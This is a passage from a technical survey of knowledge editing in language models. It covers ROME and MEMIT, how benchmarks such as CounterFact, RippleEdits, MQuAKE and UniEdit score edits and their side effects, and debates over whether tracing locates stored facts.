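The key (1,0) now returns (0,1), as intended, and the key (0,1) still returns (0,1). But the edit also changed the output for a nearby key, (0.8, 0.6), which might belong to a similar subject. That key used to return (0.8, 0.6) and now returns (0, 1.4).

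The general formula explains why. For any key $k$,

$$\hat W k = Wk + \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

Every other key receives the same change as the edited one, multiplied by a measure of how much the two keys overlap. For the key (0.8, 0.6), the multiplier is 0.8.

The matrix $C$ is meant to reduce this damage. Suppose the layer had also learned the key (0.8, 0.6) nine times. The same edit then applies to that key with a multiplier of only 0.19, so the layer returns about (0.61, 0.79). The edit does more damage to the rarer key (0,1), which now returns (1.02, −0.02). The formula minimizes total error over the sampled keys, so it protects common directions even when that increases the error on uncommon ones.

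Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to keep them apart, but editing one subject still affects others. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on facts about 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings, and the model's internal vectors for the entities formed rings too. Changing one fact with ROME distorted the whole arrangement, more so when the new answer was further from the old one on the ring. They saw a similar effect for the days of the week in Llama and Mamba models.

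### CounterFact

Using zsRE, Meng and colleagues couldn't tell which editing methods damaged unrelated knowledge. After edits by seven methods, GPT-2 XL's accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated questions stayed within one point of the unedited model's.

They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts. Each record starts from a true fact in Wikidata and swaps its object for another of the same kind. One record moves a Turkish university to Scotland:

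| Part of the record | Number | Example | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 1 | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow |
| Paraphrase prompts | 2 | Gazi University is headquartered in | Glasgow |
| Neighbourhood prompts | 10 | Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in | Ankara |
| Generation prompts | 3 | Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by | Text that fits Glasgow |

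The neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects that share the old object. Meng and colleagues chose these subjects because their keys are likely to lie close to the edited key, like (0.8, 0.6) in the example above.

Under CounterFact's lenient scoring rule, an edit or paraphrase prompt passes if Glasgow is more probable than Ankara. For neighbourhood prompts, Ankara must be more probable. Without any edit, GPT-2 XL passes 22.2% of the edit prompts because it already assigns the new, false object a higher probability than the true one. Meng and colleagues also reported the average gap between the two probabilities, which is a stricter measure. On GPT-2 XL, MEND passed 65.4% of paraphrase prompts, but the new object's probability was only 12.2 percentage points higher on average, compared with 62.7 points for ROME.

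CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts always change the subject, so they don't test whether editing one fact about Gazi University alters others, such as when it opened. This omission favours ROME, because prompts about those other facts produce nearly the same key as the edit and so retrieve the new value. Only the second term in the search for $v_*$ discourages these errors.

### Results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

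Each method made one edit at a time. The figures are percentages of prompts passed, over 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J.

| Method | GPT-2 XL: reliability | Generalization | Neighbourhood | GPT-J: reliability | Generalization | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
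| Fine-tuning with a cap | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | – | – | – |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME avoided two failures of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J made every edit succeed, but the model then got nearly 90% of the neighbourhood prompts wrong. After an edit that moved Gazi University to Glasgow, for example, it would usually rate Glasgow above Ankara for other Turkish institutions too. Capping how far each weight could move, as Zhu and colleagues had proposed, protected the neighbouring facts, but the edits then held for fewer than half of the paraphrased prompts.

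The trained editors did even worse on neighbourhood prompts when Meng and colleagues trained them on CounterFact itself. On GPT-2 XL, MEND's generalization rose to 97.0%, but it passed only 5.5% of these prompts.

The ranking was similar for longer generated texts. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that Loch Lomond was nearby, although the edit hadn't mentioned the lake. Fifteen volunteers compared texts for 50 edits and were 1.8 times more likely to judge ROME's text consistent with the new fact than text from capped fine-tuning. They also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, which the automatic measure of repetition had not detected. In other samples, the model changed what kind of thing the subject was. After an edit crediting the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, it described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

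A ROME edit also works in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in another city doesn't change what it names as a landmark of Seattle, which requires a separate edit.

These models are old and small, and the results cover one edit at a time on short prompts. Later work found that models collapse under repeated ROME edits, and that edited models can give the new object even when the prompt negates the fact.

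### MEMIT: thousands of edits over several layers

ROME forces one key to return one exact value. With thousands of new facts, exact constraints would compete with each other and with everything the layer already holds. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the constraint with a compromise. Their editor, MEMIT, looks for a change $\Delta$ that keeps the old outputs roughly the same and brings the new ones close to their targets. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, describe the objective as a preservation term plus a memorization term:

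$$\min_\Delta\ \|\Delta K_0\|^2 + \|(W_0+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

The columns of $K_0$ are old keys, those of $K_1$ are the keys of the edited subjects, and those of $V_1$ are their new values. Let $R = V_1 - W_0K_1$ be the gap between the new values and what the layer returns now. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta K_0K_0^\top + (\Delta K_1 - R)K_1^\top = 0$, and therefore

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

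Here $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets the weight given to the old keys. With one edit, and $W_0$ and $C_0$ both the 2-by-2 identity, the key (1,0) returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway to the target (0,1), which ROME reached exactly. The nearby key (0.8, 0.6) now returns (0.4, 1.0), so it moves half as far as it did under ROME.

MEMIT also divides the work among layers. Tracing on GPT-J pointed to a range, layers 3 to 8, and MEMIT edits all six. For each fact $i$, it first finds a vector $z_i$ which, in place of the subject's vector at layer 8, makes the model give the new object. It then works upwards from layer 3. At layer $l$, each fact's column of $R$ is

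$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{z_i - h_i^{(8)}}{8 - l + 1}$$

MEMIT therefore tries to close a sixth of the gap at layer 3, a fifth of what is left at layer 4, and so on up to layer 8, where it tries to close all that remains. After editing each layer, it runs the model again because the change alters the keys in the layers above. Each matrix changes less than it would if the whole edit were made there.

The following percentages are for GPT-J after 10,000 CounterFact edits. MEMIT made them as one batch, while ROME applied them one after another.

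| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's three scores near 50% are at chance level, since each prompt compares only two answers. MEND's neighbourhood score is high because MEND hardly changed the model. Fine-tuning scores reasonably well, but the fine-tuned model generates heavily repetitive text. After MEMIT's edits, the model's text was nearly as varied as the original model's, but its neighbourhood score fell by about ten points.

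MEMIT also did well under stricter scoring. On 10,000 true facts from zsRE, where the new answer had to be the model's top prediction, it got 96.7% of edit prompts and 89.7% of paraphrases right. On GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, MEMIT's CounterFact scores were 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%. With ten or fewer edits, ROME still performed well and generalized better than MEMIT, probably because of its exact constraint.

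The 10,000 edits took over seven hours on one graphics processor, compared with 29 minutes for fine-tuning. According to Gupta and colleagues, estimating $C_0$ before the first edit also meant running 44 million tokens through the model, which took about 36 hours for GPT-J. They found that most of this was unnecessary. The formula needs an invertible matrix, which requires about as many independent keys as a key has dimensions, or 16,384 for GPT-J. Using twice that number gave nearly the same editing scores as the full 44 million. Llama 2 needed somewhat more, but less than 0.3% of the original amount.

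### Does tracing find the right layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues argued that ROME's success supported their account of where facts are stored. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalization peaked at layer 18, within the range they had identified by tracing. When they changed attention weights in a late layer instead, the model repeated the new fact on the edit prompt but failed on paraphrases.

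That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked the link fact by fact, tracing 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, sometimes at layers 1–3 and sometimes at layers 16–20. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and measured what fraction of the possible increase in the new object's probability each edit achieved.

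Tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict whether an edit at that layer would succeed, though it should if edits work by overwriting stored facts. In GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and about zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

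The 94.7% figure needs some care because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. Success on paraphrases varied more. There, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation and tracing added 2.4 percentage points, which is still a small contribution. Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE, with MEMIT and fine-tuning, and with the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

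They also changed the task, in case tracing was relevant to some other kind of edit. They tried erasing the true fact, strengthening it, and restoring whatever the model had answered under noise. In the variant closest to tracing, they trained the model to give the true answer despite a noisy subject. Tracing helped most in that variant, but it added only about three percentage points to the explained variation.

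The experiment undermines one step in the original argument, because if an edit succeeds at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is no evidence that layer 6 held the old fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, so many layers could store a fact but only some do. Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar for the middle layers, which fits the new results.

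The tracing measurements still hold. Restoring a middle-layer vector at the subject's last token brings the answer back, and ROME works better at that token than at others. Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt, not where changing the weights would best alter the answer.

The same problem affects claims about behaviours other than factual recall. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied 16 attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that earlier work had linked to truthful answers in a 7-billion-parameter model. With the earlier intervention method, those heads worked far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best intervention at each location, and 16 random heads did just as well. Of 24 randomly chosen single heads, five each matched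 the effect of fine-tuning the whole model. The earlier difference came from a weak intervention, so it was little evidence about the heads themselves.

Hase and colleagues' results suggest that, when editing, it is better to pick one good layer for the model than a different layer for each fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this with R-ROME, a variant of ROME, on GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 and Gemma 3. They tried every layer for every fact, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole set. On CounterFact, the single layer reached at least 98.7% reliability on all three models, compared with 100% when the layer was chosen for each fact. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where the single layer scored 85.4% on Gemma 3 and the layers chosen for each fact scored 93.0%. The layer selected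 by averaging tracing results scored 68.2%.

Tracing still did better than choosing a layer at random. Datta and colleagues usually got better results than tracing, with far less computation, by choosing the layer where the gradients for the old and new answers were most similar. Papers still differ in how they choose layers. *Moir* (2026) uses tracing, while *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traced Gemma 2 and then compared eight ranges of layers by editing 1,000 facts in each. Park and Jo chose their layers by measuring edits directly.

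## 2023: Testing what else should change after an edit

After an edit that moves Gazi University to Glasgow, CounterFact tests whether the model gives the new location when prompted in several wordings. A model can pass by linking the two names and changing nothing else, so that it answers "Glasgow" when asked for the city but still answers "Turkey" when asked for the country. This was the main objection to the high scores of ROME and MEMIT. An edit is of little use if the model can only repeat the new fact, because many questions depend on a fact without asking for it directly.

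In 2023, Yao and colleagues proposed a portability score to test whether an edit also changes what follows from the edited fact. Two larger benchmarks from the same year, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, tested these consequences in much more detail, and editors that change a model's weights did badly on both.

### The ripple effect

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, treat what a model knows as a set of triples:

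$$\mathcal{K} = \{(s_i, r_i, o_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

For an edit $\delta: (s,r,o)\rightarrow(s,r,o^*)$, they define the ripple effect $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ as the set of triples that the model has to add, change or delete so that $\mathcal{K}$ describes the world after the edit. They call the size of this set, $|\mathcal{R}(\delta)|$, the edit's severity. Moving Rome to France is a severe edit, because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in the city. Giving the musician Prince another sibling affects far fewer facts.

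Because a ripple effect can be very large, Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. The table applies their six criteria to an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

| Criterion | What it tests | Question | Answer that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the logic of the relation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
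| Compositionality I | The edit combined with a fact about the new object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | The edit combined with a fact that leads to the subject | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Another name for the subject | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
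| Preservation | Other correct answers to the edited question | Which sibling of Prince is not Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Preservation and relation specificity test that an edit does not alter facts that must stay the same. These facts lie outside the formal definition of $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$, but they matter just as much to anyone using the model.

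The two compositionality criteria combine two relations into one. If $r$ is "sibling" and $r'$ is "profession", then $r \circ r'$ is "profession of the sibling". Compositionality I starts from a fact about the new object, $(o^*, r', z^*)$, and requires the edited model to know $(s, r\circ r', z^*)$. Compositionality II starts from a fact whose object is the edited subject, $(s', r', s)$, and requires the model to know $(s', r'\circ r, o^*)$. A Compositionality II prompt does not name Prince, so the model has to work out who founded Paisley Park Records before the edit can have any effect.

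### Building RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues drew their edits from Wikidata, an open database of facts. They took 2,000 facts from entries that had changed in the 250 days after July 2022, 1,000 random facts, and 1,000 facts about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. They used the recent facts as edits without changing them. In the other two groups, they replaced each fact's object with another of the same type, so the capital of France might become London. The better figure for the size of RippleEdits is 4,000 edits, which matches both the sum of the three groups and the data table, although the paper's abstract gives 5,000.

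Cohen and colleagues wrote a sentence template and logical rules by hand for each of 54 relations. One rule, for example, identifies a person's new siblings when an edit changes their mother. They applied these to Wikidata to generate an average of 19 to 27 questions per edit, or about 98,000 in all. In a random sample of 200, every question made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

Cohen and colleagues kept an edit only if the model gave the new object when asked directly, so that a wrong answer to a related question couldn't come from a failed edit. Like Yao and colleagues, they kept a question only if the unedited model could already state the background facts correctly, such as Carminowe's occupation.

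For LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2023, this filter kept an average of 847 of the 2,000 recent edits, with 44% of their questions. It kept 784 of the 1,000 edits about popular subjects, with 87% of their questions. Each model is therefore tested on its own selection, which makes comparisons between models less exact than comparisons between editors on one model.

### Weight edits against a one-line prompt

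Cohen and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and MEND on GPT-2 XL only. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, although every edit tested had succeeded on the direct question.

Even these averages overstate performance on the harder criteria, because they weight all six equally and subject aliasing was easy, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. The percentages below are for GPT-2 XL on four harder criteria, averaged over the three groups of edits.

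| Editor | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

The low scores for relation specificity confirm a suspicion that CounterFact misses damage to other facts about the edited subject, which it doesn't test. On this model, ROME preserved about three quarters of CounterFact's neighbourhood facts, but only 37.6% of the facts about the subject itself that RippleEdits tests.

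Logical consequences were especially hard to get right for well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because a model has learned many more facts that depend on a popular one. Larger models did better under ROME, but the average for GPT-NeoX was still far from perfect.

As a baseline, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". This in-context edit beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA, averaged across the three groups. With the same prompt, GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model they could use only through an interface, scored 82.8% on recent facts, 90.3% on random ones and 77.7% on popular ones. LLaMA did about as well or better on the recent and popular groups, so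 the prompt's advantage didn't depend on a very large model.

GPT-3 still answered only 33.3% of the logical generalization questions correctly for recent facts and 31.0% for popular ones. To find out what was going wrong, Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures for each combination of model and method. These are the shares for the two larger models:

| Model and method | Old answer | Abstained | Wrong or unrelated answer |
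|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX, prompt | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA, prompt | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In most failures, the model no longer gave the old answer but did not give the right one either. When the edit was given in the prompt, the model usually abstained, writing something like "unknown" or "a mystery". RippleEdits counts this as a failure, but it is less serious than inventing an answer, and a model told to imagine an arbitrary new relative may have no good basis for saying more. In a further sample of 100 logical questions, GPT-3 abstained 49% of the time and LLaMA 28%, which may explain why GPT-3, the larger model, scored lower on them.

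### MQuAKE: following a chain of facts

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests only whether an edit also changes the model's answers to related questions that take several steps. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also give a different answer when asked who is married to the prime minister.

The questions come from walks of two, three or four steps through a part of Wikidata with 37 common relations and the most common 20% of entities. At least one fact along each walk gets a new object. GPT-3.5 then turned each walk into three differently worded questions, and an edited model passes if it answers any of the three correctly. One set has 9,171 cases with false facts, and another has 1,868 with facts that changed in the real world. Most later papers use 3,000 of the cases with false facts.

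Models changed with existing editors often handled paraphrases of the edited fact but failed on questions that combined it with other facts. In the tests for *MQuAKE*, GPT-J answered 43.4% of the multi-hop questions before any edit, but only 7.6% after ROME had installed the new facts. Its general ability to combine facts was evidently not enough for it to combine them with an edited one.

The design of locate-and-edit methods may partly explain why they fail on chains of facts. ROME stores the new value under a key that the model produces when it reads the subject's name in the middle layers. In a chain, the edited subject may be an intermediate answer that never appears in the prompt. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) argues that the edits fail because they change shallow layers, while the model looks up later facts in a chain at deeper ones.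 If so, the model would reach the edited subject only after passing the layer that holds the edit. This can't be the whole problem, though, because ROME scored almost the same on both kinds of compositionality in RippleEdits, and in one of them the prompt names the subject.

The final answer alone doesn't show which reasoning step failed, so *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited step, the unedited step and the full question separately. The edit is in the first step of 240 questions and the second step of 359. A model can also reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. To detect this, *PokeMQA* (2023) asks the model to break the question into steps and gives credit only if every intermediate answer is right.

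### Errors in MQuAKE

Many later editors were tested only on MQuAKE. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, audited the dataset and reported that up to 33% or 76% of its questions and labels were corrupted, depending on which of two ways the test was run.

The 33% figure applies when a tester installs the edits from all 3,000 cases in the common subset together. Some cases then contradict others. For example, one case might change a person's citizenship while another expects an answer that depends on the original citizenship. This affected 998 cases, compared with 14 when the tester installed the edits from only 100 cases.

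The 76% figure applies when a tester installs the edits from 100 of the cases with real changes and then asks the questions from every case, edited or not. The edits change the correct answer to 1,421 of the 1,868 cases, but the labels still give the old answers. The original MQuAKE paper and most of its successors asked only about edited cases, so this problem didn't affect their scores. Zhong and colleagues think such tests should include unedited cases, because most questions in ordinary use concern facts that nobody has edited. When they included unedited cases, existing methods often retrieved an irrelevant edit and used it in the answer.

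Other errors don't depend on the number of edits. In 672 cases of the common subset, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. One case is supposed to ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three wordings ask for Mohler's own religion, so an edit to his employer shouldn't change the answer. Two edits also conflict because they name different manufacturers for the Ford Mustang, Nintendo and Fiat.

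These errors are too few to account for MQuAKE's main result. In the full set of false facts, 2,830 of 9,171 cases (31%) have incomplete questions. If GPT-J had failed all of those and answered the rest correctly as often as before editing, it would still have scored about 30%, well above 7.6%. The errors matter more when comparing later methods, because the differences can be smaller and a method can gain by fitting the dataset's quirks. Zhong and colleagues found that many of the methods did exploit such quirks, and that their own simple method outperformed them on the corrected data.

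### Looking harder for unwanted changes

The opposite failure is an edit that also changes unrelated answers. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. Just mentioning the Louvre could then make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call this a "loud fact". CounterFact can't detect it because its neighbourhood prompts don't mention the edited subject.

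Their stricter test, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact in front of each neighbourhood prompt. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model reads a sentence stating this and then has to complete "The native language of Montesquieu is". It passes if it still gives French a higher probability than English. The scores for single edits to GPT-J are shares of prompts passed:

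| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Capped fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The unedited model's score also fell by 0.20, probably because models tend to repeat words they have just read, so that part of the drop isn't an effect of editing. The remaining drop for ROME and MEMIT is more than 0.2, which puts both behind capped fine-tuning, although it had scored no better than either of them on the original prompts. Capped fine-tuning still isn't the better editor overall, because its edits often fail on paraphrases.

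CounterFact's rule also compares only two words, so an edit can make "Vatican" much more likely without affecting the score. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' probabilities over all possible next tokens. Adding the edited fact to the prompt increased this divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT on GPT-J, compared with 1.6-fold for capped fine-tuning.

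Any list of prompts covers only a few of the facts that an edit might damage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, try to get around this with EVK-Bench, which doesn't need a written question for each fact. They take the vectors $E$ that represent the tokens of a prompt and add random noise:

$$\tilde{E} = E + \Delta, \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise falls on the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. Each noisy input stands for some neighbouring piece of knowledge, though it may not correspond to any sentence. Liu and colleagues run it through the model before and after editing and compare the final vectors $h$:

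$$\text{Embedding stability} = \cos(h_{\text{before}}, h_{\text{after}})$$

EVK-Bench has 6,000 noisy inputs based on 2,000 CounterFact prompts, plus 5,000 ordinary prompts scored the same way. After 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL with AlphaEdit, a 2024 locate-and-edit method designed to protect existing knowledge, reliability on CounterFact was 99.6%. But embedding stability was 67.7 out of 100, and stability on the ordinary prompts was 75.6.

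Liu and colleagues conclude that conventional benchmarks overestimate how robust edits are. Their evidence is weaker than the gap between 99.6 and 67.7 suggests, because one number is a success rate and the other measures the angle between two vectors, which can change without changing any answer. Embedding stability also ranks the six editors they tested in the same order as CounterFact's locality score on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so it isn't clear how much new information it provides.

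The noisy inputs may be more useful during editing than as a test. When Liu and colleagues penalized changes to the model's predictions on them, AlphaEdit's locality on a Llama 3 model rose from 77.2% to 80.0% on CounterFact, which uses ordinary text. Reliability stayed the same, but generalization fell by about 1.5 points.

### Covering more facts and more kinds of consequence

RippleEdits and MQuAKE cover a few dozen relations each and were first tested on models that are now several years old. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 311,000 entries in 25 fields, from biology to literature. It draws on a cleaned copy of Wikidata with 29.9 million entities and about 2,400 relations. Each entry has an edit, a question whose answer should reflect the edit, and one whose answer should not.

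To write the questions, Chen and colleagues sampled chains of connected facts around the edited triple and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to turn them into sentences. If a chain contains the entire triple, the answer should reflect the edit. If it contains only the subject, the relation or the object, or none of these, the answer should stay the same. This procedure can combine difficulties that earlier benchmarks tested separately, such as a reversed relation, another name for the subject and several steps of reasoning.

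Their "generality" score covers both paraphrases and consequences, so it combines generalization with portability. The percentages below are for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

| Editor | Where the edit goes | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| ROME | Weights | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
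| AlphaEdit | Weights | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| T-Patcher | Added neurons | 73.0 | 49.8 | 83.3 |
| GRACE | Memory of replacement vectors | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| SERAC | Memory with a second model | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| IKE | Prompt with worked examples | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

UniEdit uses true facts from Wikidata, some of which the model already knows, and the unedited model scores 51.8% for generality. ROME, T-Patcher and GRACE all score within about two points of that, so they added practically nothing beyond the edited sentence itself. GRACE is the clearest case of an edited model repeating a fact without being able to use it, because its reliability is nearly perfect but its generality does not improve.

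IKE, which edits through the prompt, did best on the consequences of an edit, as prompting had in RippleEdits, this time with a newer model and far more varied questions. But IKE also had the lowest locality, and its worked examples may have helped it with this style of question. SERAC depends on training with similar examples, and its generality fell considerably when Chen and colleagues trained it on one field at a time, using GPT-2 XL.

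Combining several difficulties in a question usually lowered generality. Adding steps to a locality question, however, didn't lower locality and sometimes raised it, probably because a longer question has less in common with the edit and is less likely to trigger it. More complicated questions can therefore make a benchmark's locality test easier.

Another way to widen coverage is to let software find the rules that Cohen and colleagues wrote by hand. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) started from 831 questions in MLaKE, a multilingual editing benchmark, and 961 in MQuAKE. They collected facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and used a program called AMIE3 to find rules in them. A language model then wrote questions based on the rules.

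Moteu Ngoli and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the expected answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The largest gap between edited and related MLaKE facts was for capped fine-tuning on GPT-2 Large, which scored 24.6 on edited facts and 0.5 on related ones. ROME fell from 10.2 to 6.1 on the same model. The low scores on edited facts are a warning sign, since ROME had near-perfect reliability on GPT-2 XL in its original tests. The study tested only GPT-2 models, all from 2019.

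Knowledge Neurons, an editor that changes a few individual neurons, scored 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on the related ones. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take this as a sign that its edits generalize well, but that interpretation is hard to accept. If a model can't reproduce an edited fact, the edit has probably not spread to other facts. The unedited model may already have answered the related questions correctly. One sample question, about Carl Sagan's occupation, comes from a pattern about pages that share a thumbnail picture. The results don't include scores for the unedited models, which would help to settle this.

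### When nobody knows what should follow

Some of the mined patterns are only tendencies. In one example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, and the benchmark's correct answer is that her husband becomes Australian too, because spouses usually share a citizenship. A model that still called him British would be scored as wrong, even though that answer is reasonable.

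Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this difficulty goes well beyond badly chosen rules. Editing a model resembles what philosophers call belief revision, the question of how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs after learning something new. After decades of work, philosophers still haven't agreed on a general answer that benchmark builders could use.

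If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, Obama could now be Canadian, Trudeau could be American, or both could come from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is unclear which of these worlds that is. An edit that only denies a fact has the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they could live in many other places, and there is little reason to prefer one.

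It is even harder to determine what else should change after a drastic edit. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and called it rock, or the history of the solar system might have been so different that there were no astronauts. Hase and colleagues point out that such edits would best test whether an editor can change a model's deepest assumptions, but nobody can specify the correct answers for them.

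Ordinary counterfactual edits leave out information too. An edit that puts the Space Needle in London gives no source or context to show whether the tower was moved there or had always stood there. The two readings imply different histories for Seattle. Similarly, if Cairns became Australia's capital, it might stay in Queensland, or the government might make it a separate territory, as it did with Canberra.

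The main example in RippleEdits has this problem. When an edit makes Carminowe Prince's sibling, Prince's mother is supposed to stay the same. But Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule that siblings have the same mother, and under that rule Prince's mother should change to Carminowe's. Changing Carminowe's mother instead, or making the two men half-brothers, would be just as consistent.

Even true edits can have uncertain consequences. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, it should adjust the probability that the species is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. Averaging their estimates can hide a split between two groups with different views. Hase and colleagues also criticize questions with several correct answers, such as a CounterFact prompt about Tom Hanks's profession for which the expected answer is "actor", although a web search lists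 13 professions for him.

Benchmark builders mostly avoid the problem by narrowing what they test. Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edit and use relations with rules they can write down. They acknowledge that they don't check distant facts, such as whether changing France's capital affects Poland's population, because no automatic procedure can decide which facts ought to change. UniEdit and the recent part of RippleEdits use true facts, so the correct answers come from the real world. EVK-Bench doesn't need answers, so its results don't show whether a change near the edited fact is damage or a proper consequence of the edit.

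Hase and colleagues instead built a small artificial dataset of sentences about people and places from Wikidata, and chose how the facts depend on each other. For example, someone who studied at a school of architecture is likely but not certain to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian statistical model to the same data. After an edit to where someone studied, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that the person is an architect, which they can compare with the edited language model's probability.

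The language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the correct ones after edits. An arbitrary answer key can't explain this divergence, at least in the artificial world. The result is weaker evidence about large commercial models, which are trained on far more text and may have learned to relate facts better.

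## 2022–2025: Editing through the prompt instead of the weights

The "Imagine that" line, which beat ROME on the consequences of an edit in RippleEdits, is the simplest form of in-context editing. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the question and $f$ for the new fact, the probability of an answer $y$ after a weight edit or an in-context edit is, respectively,

$$P_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(y\mid x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad P_{\theta}(y\mid f, x)$$

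The fact reaches the answer through attention. In simplified form, the sum that attention adds at token $t$ is
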